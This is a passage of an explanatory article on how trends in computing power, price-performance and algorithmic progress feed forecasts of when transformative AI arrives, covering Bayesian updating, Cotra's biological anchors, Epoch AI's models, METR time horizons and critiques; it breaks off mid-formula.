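# How hardware trends change forecasts of when transformative AI arrives

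## Computing power, AI timelines and what updating means

Computing power is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence (AI), alongside data and better algorithms, and it is the easiest to measure over long periods. For several decades, forecasters have used its growth to estimate the arrival date of AI that could change the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Critics reply that nobody can derive such a date from a hardware trend.

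Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research institute that collects data on the field, shows that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Two people can accept this figure and still disagree about what it implies for timelines. The first reasons that AI systems have improved as the computation behind them grew, and that because this growth is continuing, machines able to do most human work are probably near. The second concludes nothing about dates, because nobody knows how to write the software for such a machine and faster computers don't solve that problem.

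Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* defends a view close to the first reader's, that the availability of computing power is the most important factor in AI progress. According to the paper, many AI researchers used to believe that general AI would come from the right theory of intelligence, but impressive results repeatedly came only once computing was cheap enough for simple methods to work. If that account is right, hardware was necessary for past progress. The second reader can accept this and still doubt that hardware will be sufficient for the next step.

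### Counting computation

The usual unit of calculation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of calculation, while FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures speed. People often confuse the two because they look almost identical. In this field, "compute" means the amount of calculation.

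Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model, that is, to adjust the model's internal numbers on data until it performs well. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of xAI's language model Grok 4, at roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need almost 16,000 years to perform that many.

With numbers of this size it is easier to talk in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold increase is three of them. This is also why nearly every chart of computing power has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Suppose a quantity starts at C₀ and grows by a constant factor g every year. After t years it is

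C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ g.

That is the equation of a straight line in t, with slope log₁₀ g. Fivefold annual growth gives a slope of log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and a doubling time of log 2 divided by log 5, or 0.43 years (a little over five months). On a linear axis, a quantity that starts at 1 and grows fivefold a year reaches 125 after three years and 3,125 after five. The three-year value is only 4% of the way up the chart, so almost all of the rise appears in the last two years, even though the growth rate is constant.

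A real change in growth rate appears as a bend on a logarithmic axis. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 notable AI systems going back to 1952 and found such a bend around 2010. Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before then and about every six months afterwards, as researchers took up deep learning (training large, many-layered neural networks).

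### Three trends that people confuse

Moore's law, as Moore stated it, is about the number of components on a chip, not how fast a computer runs. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, described a trade-off in manufacturing. Putting more components on a circuit spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past a certain point so many circuits come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. At any time, then, some number of components per circuit gives the lowest cost per component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put that number at 50, noted that it had been growing by about a factor of two a year, and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law. By then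 the law was becoming a target as well as an observation, because chip makers planned their work around keeping up with it.

Price-performance is the amount of computation that one dollar buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks it for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip on which developers do most AI training, by dividing each chip's speed in FLOP/s by its price in constant dollars. Multiplying the result by the number of seconds the chip will work gives FLOP per dollar. A chip that costs $30,000, performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at full speed for three years delivers about 3×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, excluding the cost of electricity and buildings.

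How fast price-performance improves depends on which chips one counts. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which uses older data, found a doubling every 2.46 years across GPUs in general, slightly slower than the two years associated with Moore's law. A newer Epoch AI estimate, which weights each AI chip by how much buyers spent on it, puts growth in performance per dollar at 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years. That growth was uneven, as price-performance barely moved until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Both estimates rely on manufacturers' specifications, and chips can fall well short of those in real use.

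Price-performance can improve even as chips get more expensive. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost at launch in 2016. It is also about 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing power.

The line on the two readers' chart shows the training compute of the largest runs, which measures the size of individual projects. It can grow much faster than hardware improves, because a developer can buy more chips and run them for longer. Epoch AI has separated these contributions for the largest runs since 2018, whose compute grew about 4.2-fold a year. Each year, the chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training took 1.53 times as long. These factors multiply to about 3.6 rather than 4.2 because Epoch AI lacks some of the figures for some models. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips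 account for a little over a quarter of the three factors' combined growth.

| Trend | What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, 1975 version | Components on a chip | 1.41× | 2 years | 6.6 years |
| Price-performance of AI chips, 2023 to 2025 | Performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | FLOP in a single training run | 5× | 5.2 months | 1.4 years |

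The top two rows have similar rates, which is probably why people treat them as the same thing. The bottom row grows much faster. Ten years at 1.49× a year is a factor of about 54, while ten years at 5× is a factor of nearly ten million. Higher spending accounts for most of the difference. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and 5 divided by 3.5 is about 1.4, close to the yearly gain in price-performance. It is therefore a mistake to attribute the fivefold growth mainly to Moore's law, and budgets can stop growing for reasons unrelated to chips.

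Even for training compute alone, published growth rates differ widely, and they are hard to interpret without knowing which models they cover. *AI and Compute*, an influential analysis that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in 2018, found a doubling every 3.4 months from 15 systems. A later writer added seven newer systems and concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. Sevilla and colleagues think that both analyses fitted a single trend to two different groups of models. In their data, very large models from big companies appeared in late 2015. The compute used to train them started far above the older trend and then doubled about every ten months, while compute for ordinary models kept doubling every six. They admit that they chose which models belonged in the large group partly by intuition.

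### Algorithms, transformative AI and timelines

How far a given amount of compute goes depends on algorithms as well as hardware. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this requirement halved about every nine months for the image-recognition test ImageNet. At that rate, there would be four halvings in three years, so a training run at the end of that period would need about a sixteenth of the compute to do equally well.

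Forecasters combine the two kinds of progress into effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference year. If physical compute grows fivefold a year for three years, it rises by a factor of 125. If algorithms also improve at the ImageNet rate, effective compute rises by a factor of 2,000. The algorithmic part of that figure is much less certain. Some improvements help only on the test researchers are using, so Epoch AI warns that a rate taken from one narrow task probably overstates general progress.

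Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky set out the term in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The definition specifies the AI's effect but not what kind of system it is. "Artificial general intelligence" usually means one system that can do whatever a human can, whereas a collection of narrower programs could count as transformative if together they changed the economy enough.

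"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is hard to define precisely, though. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the phrase misunderstood it. Karnofsky had offered examples, such as AI that outperforms humans in a wide array of jobs, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what it would take for such advances to cause a change on that scale. Some forecasters use a measurable threshold instead, such as the Epoch AI framework's "productivity explosion", in which economic growth speeds up at least tenfold. Two forecasts of "transformative AI" may therefore be about different events.

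An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which some stated level of AI arrives. The same framework gives a 47% chance that transformative AI arrives before 2043, and so a 53% chance that it arrives in 2043 or later, or never. People often quote only the median, the year by which the probability reaches one half, which leaves out how the probability is spread across the years. Two forecasters can share a median of 2045 while one gives a 2% chance of arrival in the next five years and the other gives 20%. News about hardware might shift the probabilities for the early years while barely changing the median.

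Researchers and writers were using hardware trends to draw up such timelines well before deep learning. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the computing capacity of the human brain in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and asked when falling prices would make a machine of that capacity affordable. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, extended the price-performance curve back to the mechanical and vacuum-tube machines that preceded the microchip, and used it to predict when machines would reach human level in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Both wrote mainly about the computing power needed to run an intelligent program. *AI and Compute* drew attention to the computation used to train one, and the compute-based models of the 2020s also focused on it. The best known is in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy,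 which estimated how much training compute a transformative system might need and when somebody could afford it.

### Bayes' rule

To update is to change how strongly one believes something in response to evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false; in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7/12 chance of winning. The rule is then

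odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from an online mathematics guide, gives a simple example of updating. A traveller knows that one of two friends, Andrew or Betty, will be waiting with a car at the airport. Each is equally likely, so the odds on Betty are 1 to 1. Then a car honks. Betty is four times as likely to honk as Andrew, so the likelihood ratio is 4, the odds on Betty become 4 to 1, and the probability that it is Betty is 80%. Only the ratio matters, so the traveller should reach the same probability whether Betty honks on 80% of pick-ups and Andrew on 20%, or Betty on 8% and Andrew on 2%. If both were equally likely to honk, the ratio would be 1 and the honk would not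 change the odds.

Each further clue multiplies the odds in the same way. The car is blue, and Andrew is twice as likely as Betty to take the blue one, which lowers the odds on Betty to 2 to 1. The car arrived before the traveller came out, and Betty is twice as likely as Andrew to be early, which returns the odds to 4 to 1. This works only if the clues are independent given who is driving. If Betty honks mostly when she has been waiting a while, the honk and the early arrival overlap, and multiplying by both ratios counts some of the evidence twice. Hardware trends overlap too. Cheaper computation is one reason training runs have grown, so a forecaster who updates fully on price-performance and then fully on training compute has moved too far.

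To update a whole timeline in the same way, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each arrival year by the probability of seeing the evidence if AI arrives in that year, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Evidence that is equally probable whatever the arrival year leaves the distribution unchanged.

Suppose the two readers of the compute chart each start with a 25% probability of transformative AI by 2045, which is odds of 1 to 3. The first thinks that growth like that on the chart is three times as probable if transformative AI arrives by then as if it does not. Her odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. The second thinks that companies would have bought nearly as many chips either way and puts the ratio at 1.1, which raises his probability to about 27%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about the likelihood ratio. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia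 of Philosophy, scientists designing an experiment can often fix the likelihoods in advance, so any remaining dispute comes down to what people believed beforehand. No such experiment is possible for the arrival of transformative AI, so the readers have to argue for their likelihood ratios as well as their starting probabilities.

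## How growth in computing power is turned into an arrival date

Forecasters who build compute models first estimate how much effective compute a transformative system would need. They then compare that with the largest training run so far and work out how many years of growth would close the gap.

### The factors in effective compute

For a single training run,

effective compute = price-performance × spending × training duration × algorithmic gain.

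Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on chips that cost $30,000 each and perform 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Each dollar buys about 3.3×10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and the cluster performs 3.3×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Running at full speed for 100 days, it delivers 2.9×10²⁶ FLOP. If better algorithms have cut the compute a model needs to a quarter of what it would have needed in the reference year, the run counts as about 1.2×10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute.

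Because price-performance and spending multiply to give training compute, their growth rates in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year add up. Training compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOM, of which better price-performance accounts for 0.17 and higher spending the rest. Epoch AI still reported that pace in November 2026, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Growth in total spending already includes the cost of longer training runs, so a forecaster who also multiplies by the growth in duration counts the extra time twice.

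Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure, and estimates of it vary widely. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a 2025 review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data. Crox estimated that algorithms were improving threefold a year and physical compute was growing 3.6-fold, somewhat slower than Epoch AI's current figure. Together, these rates mean effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude.

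### How long the hardware growth can last

Training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI found that their duration had grown 1.53-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a 100-day run becomes a year-long one in about three years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the practical maximum under current conditions. When developers reach it, training compute will grow more slowly, by about 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, unless they add chips faster to compensate.

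The leading AI companies can expand their computing power faster than the world's total for a while, because they use only part of it. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If two companies started with a fifth of the total and grew at those relative rates, their share would double in two and a half years and reach around 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the total.

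The supply of new chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, with hints of a further slowdown that weren't statistically significant. Customers want far more than suppliers can provide. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) roughly estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold. A chip serving customers can't train the next model at the same time. The price of renting a GPU for an hour had also gone up by about 30% in 2026, so developers who rent were getting less for each dollar even though new chips were better.

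By You's calculation, once the leading developers have used up their room to expand, fourfold growth in compute would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Such spending is already approaching 1% of world output. He thinks it could double repeatedly only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. This makes the forecast partly circular, because transformative AI can arrive soon only if compute keeps growing, which in turn requires AI to start transforming the economy.

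Before that point, money looks like less of a problem. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for it. Google and Broadcom, which both profit when Google's chips sell, agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without any such guarantee, but they charged 8.5% interest rather than 5.75% and would be repaid last. Anthropic's compute spending has since reached nearly $10 billion a quarter and is rising fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The companies that own most of the data centres have less spare cash. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating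 cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. One company's borrowing, with guarantees from its suppliers, is fairly weak evidence of what lenders would do if several companies wanted ten times as much.

Electricity and construction determine how fast computing power grows in the short run. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. AI computing worldwide now draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. Epoch AI finds that developers need about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, so most of the sites that could host the largest training runs of 2028 must already be planned or under construction, and forecasters can examine them now. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI describes the main trends on its dashboard as likely to continue through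 2030. You's arithmetic suggests a slowdown around 2030. A forecaster could reasonably use 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) of physical growth a year for the next few years and a lower figure after that.

### The date formula

Let R be the compute requirement, E₀ today's effective compute and g its growth in OOMs a year. After t years, effective compute is E₀ × 10ᵍᵗ. Setting this equal to R and taking logarithms gives

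t = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ E₀) / g.

The number of years remaining is the gap in orders of magnitude (OOMs) divided by the annual growth in OOMs. If the requirement is 12 OOMs above today's level, effective compute reaches it in 24 years at 0.5 OOM a year and in 12 years at 1.0. Forecasters have used rates close to both. By Alexander's account, Cotra's model and a later one by Tom Davidson had effective compute growing about 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 OOM, while Crox's figure is 1.03.

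Large errors in the requirement change the date relatively little. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than the forecaster thought, the gap is 15 OOMs rather than 12, and the date is six years later at the slower rate or three years later at the faster one. The date is more sensitive to the growth rate, because the whole gap is divided by g. With a gap of 12 OOMs, lowering g from 0.5 to 0.4 adds six years, as much as the thousandfold error adds at the slower rate.

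Nobody knows the requirement, so forecasters give it a probability distribution. Suppose the gap is normally distributed with a mean of 12 OOMs and a standard deviation of 3. The 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.28 standard deviations from the mean, at 8.2 and 15.8 OOMs. At 0.5 OOMs of growth a year, that range puts arrival between about 16 and 32 years from now, with a median of 24. At 1.0 OOM a year, the range is about 8 to 16 years. Faster growth makes the forecast date earlier and narrows its range, because each OOM of uncertainty corresponds to less time.

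The formula gives much shorter waits with the 2023 numbers from Epoch AI's compute-based framework. That essay centres the requirement on 10³² FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOMs. It defines transformative AI to mean that world output or energy use rises more than 30% above its previous peak, or that fewer than a billion humans remain alive. Grok 4, at 5×10²⁶ FLOP, falls 5.3 OOMs short of the central value. At 0.7 OOM a year and with no algorithmic progress, the wait is 7.6 years from Grok 4, with a 10–90% range of about 2 to 13 years. Any algorithmic progress since 2023 shortens the wait.

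About 4% of that distribution lies below the compute used to train Grok 4, which has not transformed the economy. A careful forecaster removes the part already shown to be too low and rescales the rest. Forecasters have to judge how much to remove, because a system only slightly larger than today's might still be enough.

The formula estimates when somebody could train the system, and its economic effects may come later. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), guessed that engineering, training and economic effects might take up to four years more. Running the system also takes hardware. The Epoch AI framework estimated that all the AI chips in the world in 2023 could perform at most about 10²² operations a second. If human-level software needed 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common estimate for the brain, those chips could have run about 10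 million human-equivalent workers, against a human labour force of around three billion. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of some 20 million H100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2023). The same calculation then gives about 80 million workers, still under 3% of the labour force.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra used biology to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would require, reasoning that the human brain is the only known example of the kind of intelligence to be built. Alexander's summary of her report, *Biological Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten, sets out the steps.

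Cotra started from an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between nerve cells), each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal is equivalent to about one FLOP. This gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range. Cotra guessed that artificial systems would be ten times less efficient than evolved ones, so a human-level system would need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run.

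Training the model takes far more computation than running it. If each of the model's internal numbers, or parameters, contributes about ten FLOP a second, the model has 10¹⁵ parameters. Cotra estimated, from measured relationships between a model's size and the data it needs, that training would take about 10³⁰ FLOP times a "horizon" factor. The horizon is how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well, which could be a second for pulling a slot machine's lever or ten years for founding a company. She considered short, medium and long horizons, each a thousand times as long as the one before.

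Her other anchors start from a human childhood, evolution and the human genome instead of a neural network. A childhood lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP of training in that time. Since babies inherit a brain that evolution has already shaped, she also estimates the computation performed by all nervous systems in the history of life. She multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ FLOP/s per animal, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. The last figure treats every animal as a nematode worm, because worms are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. Her genome anchor assumes a system with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, roughly 7.5×10⁸, trained over a long horizon.

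| Anchor | Training compute | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³⁰ FLOP | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10³³ FLOP | 30% |
| Genome | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁶ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The weights of the six anchors add up to 90%, which leaves 10% of the probability outside all of them. Each figure is the middle of a wide distribution. The average exponent, using the weights in the table, is about 33.

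At 2020 prices of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than the world had. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of compute needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of a country's GDP. Falling prices contribute 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, algorithms 0.10 to 0.15, and spending 0.15, for a total of about 0.4 after 2025. Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

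Alexander was uneasy that anchors spanning 17 OOMs, several of them close to guesses, mostly gave dates within twenty years of 2050. This is less surprising given the date formula, because at 0.4 OOM a year, the six OOMs between the short-horizon and long-horizon networks amount to 15 years of growth. The agreement therefore comes largely from dividing by the same growth rate and gives little independent support to any of the anchors. When Alexander changed several inputs at once, including the weights, the ceiling on spending and the speed of algorithmic progress, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But some of his changes moved the date in opposite directions, so this small shift makes the model look more stable than it is.

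Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method, but he defends it in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. On that reading, the lifetime and evolution figures are useful as rough outer limits even if nobody believes either one.

### Requirements from scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses the measured performance of language models instead of biology. These models learn to predict the next token in a text, and their loss measures how badly they predict it. As training compute grows, loss falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. Some loss always remains because human writing is partly unpredictable. The loss above that minimum, called the reducible loss, measures how much the model's output differs statistically from human writing.

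Epoch AI adds one substantive assumption, that a model is at least as competent as humans at a task if its work can't be distinguished from theirs. For example, if no judge can tell a model's mathematics papers from those of human mathematicians, the model must be at least as good at mathematics as they are, since otherwise judges could identify its papers by their mistakes.

A judge who is unsure whether a human or a language model wrote a text can use Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio at every token. If the reducible loss is ε, measured in natural logarithms, each token of human text adds ε on average to the logarithm of the odds that a human wrote it. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 means adding ln 99, or about 4.6, so an ideal judge needs about 4.6/ε tokens. That is 460 tokens, roughly a page of text, if ε is 0.01, and 4,600 tokens if ε is 0.001. Real people notice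 less than an ideal judge, so the forecasting model multiplies the number of tokens they need by a "slowdown" factor.

The forecaster then decides how long a text the system must be able to produce without detection, finds the loss that corresponds to that length, and uses the scaling law to calculate the compute needed to reach that loss. If reducible loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is training compute, then the required compute is proportional to the length raised to the power 1/α. With α at 0.15, for instance, a text ten times as long needs almost seven more orders of magnitude of compute. Choosing a length can therefore matter as much as choosing among Cotra's anchors.

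For texts longer than an average scientific manuscript, the framework's author put the requirement below about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. This figure includes an allowance because researchers measured the scaling law on general internet text, and harder material may need more compute. He regards 10³⁵ as a soft upper bound because developers might find a method that needs less compute than imitating people. However, the estimate could be too low, because a model could match human text closely on average and still fail at a few rare steps that matter a great deal. A judge would need to recognise those steps to catch the failure.

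Epoch AI built an interactive model around this requirement, and its default inputs gave a median arrival date of 2036 for transformative AI. The framework's author himself forecast 2045, after allowing for regulation, other delays and the chance that the model is wrong.

### Requirements from measured task lengths

By the mid-2020s forecasters could also start from what AI systems had already done. The research organisation METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The AI Futures Model, from the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, originally used these measurements to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder". They define this as an AI so valuable that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. An automated coder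 is less capable than transformative AI, and the model also simulates what happens after a company develops one.

Suppose the best system has a time horizon of eight working hours, and the horizon has so far doubled three times per OOM of effective compute. A forecaster who thinks an automated coder needs a horizon of one working month, or about 170 hours, would expect one after 4.4 more doublings, which take about 1.5 OOMs. If the forecaster instead requires a working year, or 2,000 hours, the increase is 2.7 OOMs. Starting from an observed capability leaves a smaller gap to guess at. These two requirements differ by only 1.2 OOMs, while neighbouring horizons in Cotra's model differ by three.

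The time horizon may not grow at a constant rate. If each doubling takes 10% fewer OOMs of compute than the one before, eight doublings need 1.9 OOMs rather than 2.7, and no number of doublings ever needs more than 3.3. The two patterns are hard to tell apart with existing data. Nobody knows what horizon would be enough, either. According to Alexander, the AI Futures forecasters guessed that AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months. Tasks in METR's tests also may not match real work of the same length.

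For these reasons, the forecasters have since added two other ways of setting the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they trust most, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers now work twice as fast with AI as without it, and full automation corresponds to working 17 times as fast, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 16 times the speed without AI, which is four doublings. If each doubling takes five months, full automation is 20 months away. Forecasters disagree less about the end point with this method, but the starting point relies partly on programmers' own impressions of how much AI helps them.

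### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's model, AI doesn't affect how fast hardware, algorithms and investment grow, even once it can do half of all research work. Davidson's 2023 model lets AI speed up all three. As effective compute grows, AI takes over a larger share of tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. It also adds to economic output, which gives companies more to invest. Growth in effective compute therefore speeds up before the final requirement is met.

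In terms of the formula, g is no longer a constant. If x is the logarithm of effective compute and g(x) is the growth rate at that level, the time to arrival is

t = ∫ dx / g(x),

taken from today's level to the requirement. Take the 12-OOM gap again, with growth of 0.5 OOM a year, and suppose that automation doubles the growth rate for the last four OOMs. The first eight take 16 years and the last four take four, so the system arrives after 20 years instead of 24. A limit on money or power would enter the same integral as a lower g.

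The size of the effect depends on how early partial automation begins. In Davidson's model, the FLOP gap is the ratio of the compute needed to automate every task to the compute needed to automate an initial portion of them. If the gap is set to 1, all tasks become automatable at the same moment and there is no period of partial automation. Epoch AI reports that the model reaches full automation around 2040 with its default settings and in 2053 with a FLOP gap of 1. Partial automation therefore shortens the forecast, counted from 2023, from 30 years to about 17. Research can speed up this much only if progress doesn't have to wait for things AI can't hurry, such as building a chip factory, which takes about three years.

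### Is it all just Moore's law?

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate calculation rested almost entirely on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper forever, somebody can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. The anchors would then affect only the date of transformative AI, because the model had already assumed it would arrive.

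Alexander replied that every forecast assumes some background conditions (Cotra's also assumes that no large meteor hits the Earth), and that working out the date under those conditions is still useful. This is a fair point, but a meteor strike is very unlikely, whereas many people doubted that chips would keep improving for another thirty years.

Cotra's own inputs allow a rough test of the objection. After 2025, cheaper compute supplies about 0.12 of the 0.4 OOM gained each year. If prices stopped falling, a 12-OOM gap would take about 44 years to close rather than 30, assuming that spending could keep doubling. But once spending reaches its ceiling of 1% of GDP, it can grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. Three more OOMs then take 11 to 13 years if compute keeps getting cheaper and 18 to 27 if it doesn't. The objection is therefore strong against dates in the second half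 of the century, which lie beyond the point where spending could still rise quickly. It is much weaker against near dates, because price-performance contributes only about a quarter of today's growth in training compute and most of the rest comes from higher spending.

Nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that the result depended heavily on Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, which she said she had spent the least time on of her four main inputs. Alexander thinks this part of the criticism mattered more than the part about Moore's law. When a model is complicated, it can be hard to see that one or two inputs largely determine its result.

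### Growth rates as single numbers

Cotra used a wide probability distribution for the compute requirement, but single values for the rates at which compute gets cheaper and algorithms improve. Hobbhahn argued that this made the model overconfident, and that both rates should be distributions that change over time.

In the earlier example, with a gap of 12 OOMs, a standard deviation of 3 and growth fixed at 0.5 OOM a year, the 10–90% range was 16 to 32 years. If the growth rate also varies, with a median of 0.5 and an 80% chance of lying between 0.35 and 0.71, the range widens to roughly 14 to 37 years. Most of the extra width is at the far end, because slow growth adds more years when the requirement is high. The median hardly moves, so anyone who looked only at medians would miss the added uncertainty.

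Hobbhahn reran Cotra's model with his own inputs. He assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every 1.3 to 1.6 years and that a transformative system would need less computation than the brain rather than more. He also cut the weights on the evolution and genome anchors to 3% and 1%. These changes moved the median arrival date from 2052 to 2036. His personal forecast at the time had a later median of 2041 and a wider spread, partly to account for uncertainty that the model left out.

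Epoch AI's interactive model addresses much of this complaint by letting users enter growth rates as ranges. Its default 80% ranges were 0.21 to 0.65 OOM a year for algorithmic improvement and 34% to 91% a year for growth in spending. But somebody still has to choose the ranges, and they can be too narrow as well. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, replaced Epoch AI's inputs for spending and algorithms with those implied by forecasters with strong track records. These forecasters expected spending to grow by only 6% to 11% a year and algorithms to improve by 0.09 to 0.20 OOM a year, so neither range overlapped with Epoch AI's. With the rest of the model essentially unchanged, its median arrival date moved from 2036 to 2065. The change in spending growth made the biggest difference, followed closely by the change in algorithmic progress.

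## How much hardware evidence should change a forecast

New figures on computing power come out every few months. How far they should move a forecaster's date for transformative AI depends largely on what she had already assumed.

A forecaster who has never seen a chart of training compute might assume that it grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, by about 0.17 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. If she believes a transformative system needs 6 OOMs more compute than the largest run so far, she expects to wait 35 years. Learning that training compute has been growing by 0.7 OOMs a year would cut her wait to under nine years, and she would be right to revise her date that much if the growth can last. A colleague who had already assumed 0.7 OOMs a year would have no reason to change their forecast after seeing the same chart.

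A year later, training compute has grown fivefold again. The colleague had given this a 90% chance and a stall 10%. She also thought that transformative AI (TAI) had a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 if growth continued and 15% if it stalled. Her overall probability was therefore

0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 15% = 37.5%.

The new figure raises her probability by only 2.5 percentage points, to 40%, because she already expected another year of very rapid growth. A stall would have cut it to 15%.

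Forecasters seem to reason this way when asked to. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on other questions) how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029, and how various test results would change their answers. Scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long machine-learning tasks, would have changed both groups' forecasts little, since many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

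### Conservation of expected evidence

The colleague's sum follows a general rule. For a hypothesis H and some evidence E that may or may not turn up,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|¬E) × P(¬E),

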